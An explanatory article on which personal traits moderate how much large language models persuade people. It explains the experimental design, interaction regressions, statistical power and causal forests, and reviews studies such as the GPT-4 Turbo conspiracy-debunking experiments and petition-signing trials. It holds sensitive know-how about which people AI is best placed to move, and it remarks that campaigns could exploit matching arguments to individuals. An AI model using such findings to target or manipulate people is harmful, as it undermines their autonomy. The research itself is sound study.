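# Which people do language models persuade most? Personal traits as moderators of AI persuasion

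## What does it mean to say that some people are easier for a language model to persuade?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write text in response to a user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since 2023, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which they instruct a model to change what people think about public policy, election candidates, charities or conspiracy theories. Most of this research measures how much people's views change on average. A smaller part compares people by politics, knowledge, personality, trust or age to find out whose views change most.

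In a typical experiment, participants rate a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), chat for about ten minutes with a model instructed to argue against it, and then rate it again. Other participants, randomly assigned to a control group, follow the same steps but chat about something unrelated. Suppose the average rating falls from 80 to 65 in the first group and from 80 to 78 in the control group. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between the two groups, which here is 13 points. It is smaller than the first group's 15-point drop because ratings drift a little when people answer the same question twice, and the control group's 2-point drop measures that drift.

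*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this design with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it over three rounds. In the original article, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The journal *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the article. According to a summary by Phelan, the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and the public dataset contained stray rows. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 have slightly smaller samples and still show a reduction of about 20%. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 with newer models have found similar average shifts in political attitudes.

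A little notation helps with the question of who moves. Every participant has two possible final ratings: Y(1) after the persuasive dialogue and Y(0) after the unrelated chat. The effect on that person is the difference between the two, and nobody can observe it, because each participant has only one of the conversations. Random assignment does let researchers estimate averages:

- across the whole sample, the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)];
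- among people who share a trait X = x, the conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

A moderator is a trait, measured before the treatment, that predicts how large the treatment effect is. If a treatment moves 30-year-olds by 16 points on average and 60-year-olds by 8, age is a moderator. Costello and colleagues looked for moderators with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many traits at once for groups with different treatment effects. Before the correction, they estimated an average fall of about 6.6 points in the least responsive group and about 20.5 in the most responsive. Such extremes always contain some noise, but taken at face value, they mean that the most responsive group moved three times as far as the least responsive, and that every group moved in the intended direction on average.

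### Three claims about a trait

People who write about susceptibility often slide between three claims, and the evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that a trait predicts what people believe. For example, people who distrust the government might rate their belief in a conspiracy theory at 85 on average, while everyone else rates it at 65. After a dialogue, the averages fall to 72 and 52, and the control groups don't change. Distrust predicts belief very well here, but both groups moved by 13 points. A survey that finds more conspiracy belief among some kinds of people therefore can't show who would give it up.

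A trait may also predict how much people change their views, which is what a moderator analysis tests. This can be true even when the first claim is false. For example, two groups may both start at 75, but one may end at 70 and the other at 55.

The third and strongest claim is that changing the trait would change how much a model persuades people. Almost no moderator result can support this claim, because researchers measure traits such as trust or knowledge rather than assign them. If people who trust AI systems more are also persuaded more, trust may be the reason, or the reason may be something that goes along with trust, such as youth, frequent chatbot use or a general readiness to accept evidence. To find out, an experimenter would have to raise trust in a random half of the sample and then run both the persuasive dialogue and the control chat within each half. A government that wants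 to protect citizens by teaching them how AI systems work is relying on the third claim, but will usually have evidence only for the second.

### A message, a dialogue or a debate

The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) adds that persuasion works through a person's own thinking, in a way that the person could in principle resist. Its definition covers both open argument and hidden manipulation. Under either definition, a person can be easy to persuade without being gullible, because persuasion includes dropping a false belief after reading good evidence as well as picking one up from invented statistics.

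Researchers use three main designs. The simplest is to have participants read a single message. This is cheap, and everyone usually reads the same text, so a difference between groups must come from the readers. Noels and colleagues report a large experiment with models of many sizes, up to GPT-4, in which one message moved policy attitudes by about 6 points.

In a multi-turn dialogue, the model responds to what each participant writes, so no two participants get the same treatment. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that a randomised trial therefore cannot control the most important variable, the intervention itself. In the transcripts of the GPT-4 Turbo experiments, they counted about 1.4 million words from the chatbot, all generated from one paragraph of instructions. Random assignment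 still protects the estimate of the average effect, but the variation in treatment makes moderators harder to interpret. If well-informed people are persuaded less, they may be better at resisting the same arguments, or they may raise harder objections and get weaker replies, and the conditional average treatment effect cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The third design is a debate in which the person and the model argue opposite sides. Participants have to defend a position in writing as well as consider one. Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran live debates of this kind with GPT-4 and found it about as persuasive as a human opponent when it had no information about the person.

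Noels and colleagues collect mixed evidence on whether a dialogue with a model is more persuasive than a single message, even though a model in dialogue can address each doubt as it comes up. One very large experiment compared the two directly and found conversation substantially more persuasive. Another found static paragraphs just as effective, and in a third, a six-turn chat moved policy attitudes no more than a single generic message did. A trait that predicts attitude change in one format may therefore fail to predict it in another.

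### Which outcome, and when

Some experiments measure belief in a factual claim, and others measure support for a policy. Another common outcome is the intention to vote for a candidate. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in three countries in which three-round dialogues shifted voters' preferences, and part of the shift lasted more than a month. A few experiments measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or donating money.

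Who is easiest to persuade can reverse depending on whether a study measures attitudes or actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other. The effect on signing was largest among people who already supported the petitions, but attitudes moved mostly among people who had not. The researchers concluded that the smaller attitude change among existing supporters was not only a ceiling effect, in which people who start near the end of a scale have little room to move.

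This analysis was exploratory and needs a replication, but its result is plausible because a sympathiser has little opinion left to change and may need only encouragement to act. Hackenburg and Hewitt's team also found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing across versions of the treatment. They had only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

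Whether someone counts as easy to persuade also depends on when the change is measured. A person who moves 20 points during a chat and drifts back within a month was easy to persuade in the short term but not lastingly. Most experiments take their main measurement within minutes of the chat.

### How far people move on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared text from a model with text or conversation from humans. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so humans and models were about equally persuasive. The studies compared models with human persuaders rather than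 with no message, so a value near zero does not mean that models failed to persuade.

The estimates from the seven studies varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation was beyond what sampling chance would produce. This variation is between studies, which differed in model, topic and format, so it does not show that some participants were more susceptible than others. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it and found that interactive designs did better after accounting for model and topic. But they fitted five coefficients for these features to only 12 estimates, and they warn about overfitting.

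Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model in their sample was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later evidence suggests otherwise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a topic outside politics. The models moved attitudes by 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments are included in the estimate, far more than any class of human persuader did.

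| Human persuaders | Their effect against control (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

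The models' speed and longer replies seem to explain most of their lead. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Prompting probably contributed to the effects too, since the researchers told the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

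For text conversations with recent models, this evidence should replace the conclusion that models and humans are equally persuasive. However, it comes from paid volunteers who agreed to talk politics with a stranger. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, an initial AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

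### What the average leaves open

An average effect of 14 points can arise in different ways. Every participant may move by 14 points, or one in five may move by 70 while the rest don't move. Some may even move away from the model's position, as long as others move far enough towards it to keep the average at 14.

A high conversion rate does not by itself show that some people are easier to persuade than others. In the first experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, 27.4% of the treated participants ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4% of the control group. But all participants had started above 50, so a uniform fall of 17 points would move everyone who began between 50 and 67 below the midpoint.

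In the transcripts, Wardle and colleagues found participants who grew angry with the chatbot and dismissed it as naive or as a mouthpiece for liberals. They suggest that the conversation may have reinforced some of these people's beliefs. This is possible, but a transcript can't show it, because nobody knows what the same person would have answered after the unrelated chat.

Comparisons between subgroups come closer to showing who is easier to persuade. Hackenburg and Wagner's team split their participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping groups, and the models' lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them. Only prior attitude and prior knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of the lead. This is good evidence that the lead is broad but weaker evidence about susceptibility, since a group that humans and models both persuade easily would show only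 an ordinary lead.

An average persuasive effect could arise in two ways. Most people may respond to the same information by moving a similar distance in the same direction, wherever they start. Political scientists call this parallel persuasion when they apply it to opposing groups. Traits would then predict people's initial views but would be weak predictors of how far they move, and conditional average treatment effects would cluster around the overall average. Alternatively, some people may be much more susceptible than the rest, and traits measured beforehand may identify them. The same traits should then keep predicting large movement when the topic, the sample and the model change.

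People may differ in how easily they are persuaded in each experiment without any general trait predicting who moves. Jones and Bergen note that different arguments may persuade different people. One person might be persuaded by statistics about immigration but not by statistics about vaccines, and the next person might be the reverse. Moderator tests could hardly distinguish this pattern from everyone moving by the same amount. A campaign could still exploit it by learning which argument suits which person, but knowing only people's general traits would help little in choosing targets unless some people are easier to persuade in general.

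## How can an experiment show that one kind of person moved more than another?

To show that a trait is a moderator, an experimenter has to compare two treatment effects. Suppose a debunking dialogue lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 13 points among people who trust the government and by 8 points among people who distrust it, each relative to a control group of similar people. If the 5-point gap is real, trust in government is a moderator. Each effect is a difference between two averages, so the gap depends on four averages, each with its own sampling error. An experiment can therefore measure the average effect precisely and still give a very imprecise estimate of the gap between groups.

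### The interaction regression

Researchers usually estimate the gap with a regression, an equation that predicts each participant's final rating:

post-belief = a + b(treatment) + c(trait) + d(treatment × trait) + e(prior belief)

Let treatment be 1 for the debunking dialogue and 0 for the control chat, and let the trait be 1 for people who distrust the government and 0 for everyone else. The coefficients then have these meanings:

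- a is the predicted final rating of a trusting person in the control group with a prior belief of zero. It fixes the starting level and has little interest of its own.
- b is the treatment effect among trusting people, here −13.
- c is the gap in final ratings between distrustful and trusting people who had the control chat and started with the same prior belief.
- d is the interaction term, the amount by which the treatment effect changes between the two groups. Here it is +5, because −13 + 5 = −8.
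- e is how much higher the final rating is for each extra point of prior belief.

Only d measures whether one group is easier to persuade than the other. If d is zero, both groups moved equally far, however large c is. For a trait measured on a longer scale, such as trust from 1 to 7, d is how much the treatment effect changes with each step up the scale.

When the trait is coded 0 and 1, b is the effect for the people coded 0, not the average effect in the whole sample. If the two groups are the same size, coding them −0.5 and 0.5 makes b the average effect across both (−10.5 in this example) and leaves d unchanged.

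The equation includes prior belief mainly to reduce noise. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and prior belief accounts for 36% of their variance. The standard deviation of the unexplained part (the residual) is then 20 points, so the experiment needs 36% fewer people for the same precision.

### How many people a moderator test needs

Suppose an experiment has 2,000 people and a residual standard deviation of 20 points. Half of them talk to the persuasive model, and the trait splits each condition in half. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000) for the average effect, or about 0.9 points. The difference in effect between the two trait groups depends on four groups of 500, so its standard error is √(4 × 20²/500), or about 1.8 points. For N people and a residual standard deviation of σ, the two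 standard errors are 2σ/√N and 4σ/√N, as the statistician Andrew Gelman showed in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. This experiment can therefore detect an average effect of 2.5 points, but a gap between the halves has to be about 5 points to be detected with the same power. If only a tenth of the participants have the trait, the gap has to be about 8 points.

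Gelman's title refers to an interaction half the size of the main effect, which is the average effect across both groups. Because the interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, it lies a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people. If the 2.5-point average effect were about 1.9 points in one half of the participants and 3.1 in the other, the experiment would need 32,000 people to detect the gap with 80% power.

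With the original 2,000 people, the power to detect that gap would be only 10%. The estimates that reached significance would average more than three times the true gap, because only an exaggerated estimate could be significant. A true gap of 1.25 points would typically be published as more than 4 points. A large moderator effect from a small experiment should therefore shrink when someone repeats the test, even if the effect is real.

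The multiplier depends on how much the groups differ. In Gelman's follow-up of the same title (2023), effects of 10 and 30 points in the two groups require four times the sample rather than 16 times, and effects of 0 and 40 require no increase. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, an experimenter who used 100 people to study an effect needs 800 to have the same power to detect a moderator that removes 70% of it.

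The rule of 16 is easier to satisfy in recent persuasion experiments with language models because their average effects are so large. With the same residual spread, detecting a 13-point average effect takes only about 75 people, so detecting a difference half that size between two equal groups takes about 1,200. An experiment with 2,000 people will usually detect the difference if one half moves by 16 points and the other by 10. More often than not, it will miss a difference between 14.5 and 11.5, which takes about 5,600 people to detect reliably. Measuring the trait poorly also makes differences look smaller. If 40% of the variation in a trust score is random error, a true difference of 5 points between people one step apart on the scale will look like 3.

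Researchers sometimes avoid this arithmetic by testing each group separately and claiming to have found a moderator when one effect is significant and the other isn't. Data Colada lists this among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions. Suppose half of the 2,000 people in the experiment move by 3 points (p = 0.02) and the other half by 2 (p = 0.11). Only the first result is significant, but the gap is 1 point with a standard error of 1.8, which is no evidence of a difference.

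### Testing many traits at once

Surveys collect many traits, and testing each one adds another chance of a false positive. A test at the 0.05 level has a 5% probability of a false positive when the trait makes no difference. For 12 independent traits that make no difference, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Real traits are correlated, which usually lowers the figure somewhat. But analysts also make choices that raise it, such as where to divide old from young or whether to drop participants who wrote very little.

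Preregistration limits these choices. Before seeing the data, researchers deposit a dated plan that lists the moderators, the expected directions and the exact tests. Readers can then tell a prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. Running 12 tests still raises the chance of a false positive, even if all 12 were planned, so researchers also need to correct for the number of tests.

The Holm correction limits the probability of any false positive across the set of tests. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12 and so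 on, then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.011, 0.030 and 0.045, and the other seven are above 0.1. Without correction, five traits look like moderators. Three remain after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and one remains after Holm's. Holm's is better for testing a few central hypotheses when even one false positive would be a serious problem, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better for finding traits to test in another experiment.

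Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used both corrections in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Their revised 2026 paper reports an experiment in which 1,523 Americans considered four policy topics, some after three-minute chats with models including GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The researchers applied the Holm correction to their three main hypotheses. They also tested six moderators in each of three sets of conversations (all conversations, those in which the model was instructed to argue a side, and those without such instructions) and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction within each set.

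Aldahoul and colleagues' results show why the corrections matter. Interest in politics seemed to increase persuasion when the model had no side to argue (p = 0.038) and to reduce it when the model had one (p = 0.049). Either result alone could have seemed like a plausible finding about politically engaged people, but neither survived correction, and they treat both as noise. One moderator, whether the model argued against the participant's own party, did survive correction in the pooled data, but its effect was the opposite of what they had predicted and their pilot had suggested. They reasonably ask for a replication before anyone treats it as established.

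### Differences that come from the scale

Even a large and perfectly replicable interaction may be a product of the rating scale. Suppose people treat the 0–100 scale as a probability and revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A given piece of evidence then multiplies everyone's odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the same number, so it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows three people who hear evidence that lowers the log-odds by 1.

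| Belief before | Belief after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 23 |
| 90 | 77 | 13 |
| 99 | 97 | 2 |

All three responded to the evidence in exactly the same way. But the undecided person's rating moved about ten times as many points as the near-certain person's, so prior belief would appear as a strong moderator in a regression on the ratings.

The same distortion affects any trait correlated with prior belief. If distrustful people start at 90 and everyone else at 65, the same evidence moves the first group by 13 points and the second by 24, so distrust appears to protect against persuasion. Controlling for prior belief in the regression does not solve this, because it accounts for different starting points but not for different treatment effects at those points. The analyst also has to add an interaction between treatment and prior belief, as Costello and colleagues did, and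 preferably check the result on the log-odds scale or among people with similar starting beliefs.

Log-odds are not always the right scale either. Many participants answer exactly 100, where the log-odds are infinite, and a rating of 80 may mean "fairly sure" rather than a probability of 0.8. The practical question can also determine which scale to use, since someone who wants to know how many people will drop below 50 cares about points.

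The same difficulty is greater for outcomes with only two answers, such as whether someone signs a petition. Suppose a conversation raises the share who sign from 50% to 62% in one group and from 90% to 95% in another. The first group gained more in percentage points (12 against 5), but the second gained more in log-odds (0.75 against 0.49). Simonsohn (2017), on Data Colada, warns that an interaction in a logistic regression, which works in log-odds, need not have the same sign as the interaction effect on the probability.

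Ceiling effects also come from the scale. A supporter who rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points, however good the argument. Someone at 100 may support the policy more strongly than the scale can record, so their support could weaken without changing their answer. Similarly, scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. Costello and colleagues found no significant fall in people's intentions to join protests in support of their conspiracy theory, but they note that few had intended to join. Turnout experiments have a similar limit among people who already plan to vote.

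Regression to the mean can make firm believers look easier to persuade than they are. Ratings include some momentary noise, which on average makes extreme ratings more extreme than the person's usual view. The next rating therefore tends to be more moderate, even if nothing happens in between. Suppose the average rating is 70 and people's second ratings are, on average, 80% as far from it as their first. Those who first answered 95 will average 90 the second time, and those who answered 55 will average 58. If a dialogue then lowers everyone's belief by 10 points, the first group falls from 95 to 80 and the second from 55 to 48, so the firm believers seem to have moved about twice as far.

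Comparing each group with its own controls removes the illusion, since both effects are then 10 points. This matters for the GPT-4 Turbo experiments of 2024, in which everyone started above 50. Selecting people this way tends to produce a small fall in belief even without persuasion, and belief in the control groups did fall, by 1% and 3% in the original article. Without a control group, a chart of change from before to after the chat provides little evidence about whether firm believers are harder to move.

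### How a causal forest works

The regression tests only the traits and combinations that an analyst writes into it. A trait may matter only above a certain level, or only in combination with another, such as youth together with high trust in AI. A causal forest searches for such patterns in the following steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the participants and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, try many ways of splitting people by a trait, such as under and over 45, and choose the split that makes the treatment effects on its two sides differ most.
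3. Repeat the search within each side until the groups are small. The result is a tree of yes-or-no questions, and the final groups are its leaves.
4. Sort the second half of the subsample into the leaves. In each leaf, subtract the average outcome of the control group from that of the treated group.
5. Grow thousands of trees from different subsamples. To estimate the conditional average treatment effect for a person with given traits, find the leaf where that person belongs in every tree and average the results.

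Statisticians call the separation between steps 2 and 4 honesty. The search in step 2 picks out groups whose effects look unusually different, and some of them look that way only by chance. If we estimated the effects from the same people, we would mistake those chance differences for real ones. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, point out that the separation wastes little information, because one participant's data can be used to choose the splits in one tree and to estimate the effects in another.

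However, honesty leaves each tree with only half its data for each task. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) contrasts it with adaptive estimation, which uses the same people's data for both tasks. According to *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023), honesty needs large samples, and adaptive forests did better in one set of simulations designed to resemble a randomised trial. In persuasion experiments with one or two thousand people, a forest is therefore best used to suggest moderators to test in the next experiment.

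Costello and colleagues grew 100,000 trees and used held-out data to check how well the forest's predictions fitted. This check is essential because a forest will produce a range of estimates even when everyone responds identically. The range is noise if the people predicted to move most don't move more than others in data the forest hasn't used.

Forests also produce a variable-importance ranking, based on how often the trees split on each trait, with splits near the top counting more. The ranking does not show whether people with more of a trait move more or less, or by how many points, and some trait comes first even if none matters. Age can rank higher than a yes-or-no question because it has dozens of places to split instead of one. Two correlated traits may share the splits, making both look unimportant. In the first GPT-4 Turbo experiment, age ranked first, although the ordinary regressions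 did not consistently show it to be a moderator.

Causal forests also cannot show that a moderating trait causes the difference in persuasion. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), which applies the method to the adoption of the euro, notes that causal forests do not create "exogenous variation where none exists".

### Traits measured after the conversation

A moderator has to be measured before the treatment, because the treatment can change anything measured afterward. Suppose a conversation with a model would move half of the participants by 20 points and the other half not at all. Half of each group trust the model beforehand, so prior trust doesn't predict who will move. After the conversation, everyone it persuaded trusts the model, while trust among the others is unchanged.

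An experimenter who measures trust only after treatment will find that 750 of 1,000 treated people trust the model. Of those 750, 500 moved by 20 points and the rest did not move, so the group's average is about 13 points. Neither the 250 treated people who don't trust the model nor the control participants moved. The regression therefore shows an interaction of about 13 points, even though trust before treatment did not predict how far people moved.

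Costello and colleagues measured institutional trust after the dialogue in their second experiment, which weakens any claim that this trust predicts who will be persuaded. They measured trust in AI before the dialogue, but a supplementary sample of 101 people shows how easily such attitudes can shift. All of them had the debunking dialogue, and their trust in AI was higher afterwards. There was no control group, so some of the rise may have another cause.

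Engagement is another trait that researchers may be tempted to compare people on but can observe only during the conversation. In 391 of Aldahoul and colleagues' chats, the participant wrote nothing during the three minutes. Dropping these participants would leave the more willing talkers in the treatment groups, while the control group would still include people who would have stayed silent. The researchers kept them in the main analysis and dropped them only in a secondary one.

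### What a non-significant interaction leaves open

A nonsignificant moderator test does not show that the effect was the same for everyone, though researchers often report it that way. Suppose that, in the experiment with 2,000 people, the estimated gap between two halves of the sample is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 5.5. These data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 5 points. To support the hypothesis of parallel persuasion, researchers need evidence that any gap is small.

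An equivalence test can show that two groups moved by similar amounts. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest gap that would matter to them, say 3 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true gap is above −3 and one of whether it is below 3. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3, and the researchers can conclude that the groups' average movements differ by less than 3 points. With 2,000 people, the 90% interval extends about 2.9 points on either side of the estimate, so this test would almost never succeed, even if both groups truly moved by the same amount. An 80% chance of success would require about 6,100 people.

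Aldahoul and colleagues apply this reasoning to an average effect. They set their smallest effect of interest at an odds ratio of 1.25 for each type of conversation, where 1 means no effect. For models without instructions to take a side, their main comparison was between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models. Because this comparison combines two such effects, its limit is about 1.56. The 95% interval ran from 0.82 to 1.17, so they could rule out an effect that large.

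Their evidence on balanced conversations, in which a model presented both sides, is weaker. They describe these as statistically indistinguishable from no conversation at all because the 90% interval, from 0.84 to 1.27, includes 1. But the interval extends just past the same limit of 1.25, so it does not show that the two conditions are equivalent.

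## Do people who hold a conspiracy theory most firmly move least?

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, such as the need for certainty, control or feeling different from other people. If believers want a theory to be true, they should ignore evidence against it, and the most committed believers should ignore it most. Another explanation is that believers have rarely seen evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing. Costello and colleagues designed their 2024 experiments with GPT-4 Turbo to test whether such evidence would change their minds.

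Costello and colleagues measured three ways of holding a conspiracy theory firmly, and the results differ. Prior belief is how sure people are that the theory is true. Belief importance is how central it is to their understanding of the world. The third measure is general belief in conspiracies, which can make one theory fit with a dozen others. Someone may be certain that Princess Diana was murdered but rarely think about it, while someone else may build a whole view of politics on a theory of election fraud that they rate at only 70.

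### How the GPT-4 Turbo experiments worked

The first experiment ran in January 2024 and the second in February and March, both with American adults from an online panel. Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description as a one-sentence claim, which the participant rated from 0 to 100.

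The researchers then dropped people who had not described a genuine conspiracy theory, who rated their claim below 50, or who said the model had summarised them wrongly. Of the 1,055 people who finished the opening questions of the first experiment, 72% remained. Their average rating was about 84, and the average in the second experiment was about 81. The analysis therefore compares firm believers, at 95 or 100, with less firm believers, at 60 or 70, and can't show how believers differ from people who doubt the theory.

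In the debunking dialogue, the researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. They also gave it the theory and the participant's reasons and rating, so it may have argued differently with someone who rated the theory 100 than with someone who rated it 60. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The control group, 40% of the sample in the first experiment, talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

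The dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The second experiment reworded the opening question, blocked participants from pasting text, and left out a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories that participants in the first experiment had rated beforehand.

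Costello and colleagues followed up with participants in the first experiment after 10 days and two months. Belief in the treated group had not changed significantly since the dialogue. The estimated drift over two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from about −2.2 to 2.3. The researchers counted 14% of participants as not completing the follow-up. When they assumed that these participants had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. By two months, however, nearly a third had dropped out. These results are averages, so they don't show whether the firmest believers kept their change as well as everyone else.

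### Certainty, importance and general conspiracy thinking

Costello and colleagues looked for moderators using generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve where an ordinary regression fits a straight line. A straight line would miss an effect that stays level up to a rating of 90 and then drops sharply, which is roughly what one would expect if a small group of believers were immune to evidence. For each measure of firmness, they fitted one model in which the treatment effect was the same at every level and another in which it could vary, then tested whether the second fitted better.

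Prior belief moderated the effect (p = 0.022). Costello and colleagues describe the relationship as U-shaped, not as a steady decline with firmer belief, though their text reports no effects at particular ratings. A straight line through a U can be nearly flat, which helps to explain why prior belief did not stand out in their large linear regression, where only two kinds of trust consistently moderated the effect.

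The result was similar in the supplementary sample of 101 less attentive survey-takers. Their belief fell by 11.0 points on average, and by 12.3 among the 57 who started at 90 or above. Because there was no control group to account for regression to the mean, this does not prove that the surest people are the easiest to persuade, but it gives no sign that they are harder to persuade.

However, the more important participants in the second experiment said the theory was to their personal beliefs or understanding of the world, the less they moved (p = 0.025). Among those who gave the highest rating, 8 on a scale from 0 to 8, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average in that experiment. In the supplementary sample, belief fell by 6.5 points among the 37 people who called their theory highly important, but the drop was not statistically significant in so small a group.

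The average importance rating was only about 3.6 out of 8. Many participants had named a theory because the researchers asked for one, and held it as an opinion rather than a deep commitment. Costello and colleagues say they do not know whether a dialogue would work on people who attend conspiracy groups or events. The slope for importance suggests that the effect on such people would be smaller than the main figures they report.

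The third measure, included only in the first experiment, was general conspiracy thinking, the average rating of the 15 well-known theories. It did not significantly moderate the effect (p = 0.108). However, in the top tenth of participants (fewer than 80 people), who endorsed nearly every theory, the effect was 9.1 points, compared with 16.8 for the whole sample. The test was too weak to distinguish a real halving of the effect from chance, so the result does not show that general conspiracy thinking makes no difference.

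Letting the effect vary with each of the three measures explained little more of the variation in people's final ratings. R², the share of variance that the model accounts for, rose by 0.002 for prior belief, 0.003 for importance and 0.002 for general conspiracy thinking, so these curves add almost nothing to a prediction of where a particular believer will end up.

But a small gain in R² can correspond to a difference that matters for groups. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and 60% of participants have the debunking dialogue. An average effect of 14 points, which is substantial, would then account for only about 7.5% of the variance. On the same assumptions, a linear moderator that adds 0.003 to R² changes the treatment effect by about 2.8 points for each standard deviation of the trait. People one standard deviation above average in importance would move about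 5.6 points less than people one standard deviation below.

Costello and colleagues also report changes in the Akaike information criterion, which give a reason for caution. This criterion measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra complexity. The change is −3.25 for prior belief and +3.12 for importance. Either the researchers subtracted in a different order in the two cases, or one of these moderators did not improve the model after the penalty for the more complex curve.

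### What the causal forest adds

The causal forest, which analyzed the traits together, ranked age highest in the first experiment, followed by trust in generative AI and general conspiracy thinking. In the second, it ranked trust in institutions (measured after the dialogue) highest, followed by trust in generative AI, age and importance. Prior belief was not among the leading traits in either experiment.

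The forest's estimates ranged from about 6.6 to 20.5 points across groups, a wider spread than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The researchers had not preregistered this analysis. For the most committed groups, the forest gave higher estimates than the smooth curves did.

| Group | Effect from the smooth curves (95% interval) | Median effect from the causal forest (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory "extremely important" to them | 5.8 (0.3 to 11.4) | 9.7 (4.5 to 17.7) |
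| Strongest general conspiracy thinking | 9.1 (2.7 to 15.4), top 10% | 15.4 (10.0 to 18.2), top 5% |

A forest uses data from people with similar traits, which pulls its estimates for small, unusual groups towards the overall average. Both methods show that the groups moved in the intended direction, but they give different estimates of how much smaller the effect is for committed believers. The reduction may be anywhere from slight to half or more.

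Costello and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on the subject of the theory, which could explain some of the differences between believers. They found no significant difference between types of theory, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, aliens and the moon landing (p = 0.21). Belief fell even in politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for fraud at the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for COVID-19 conspiracies.

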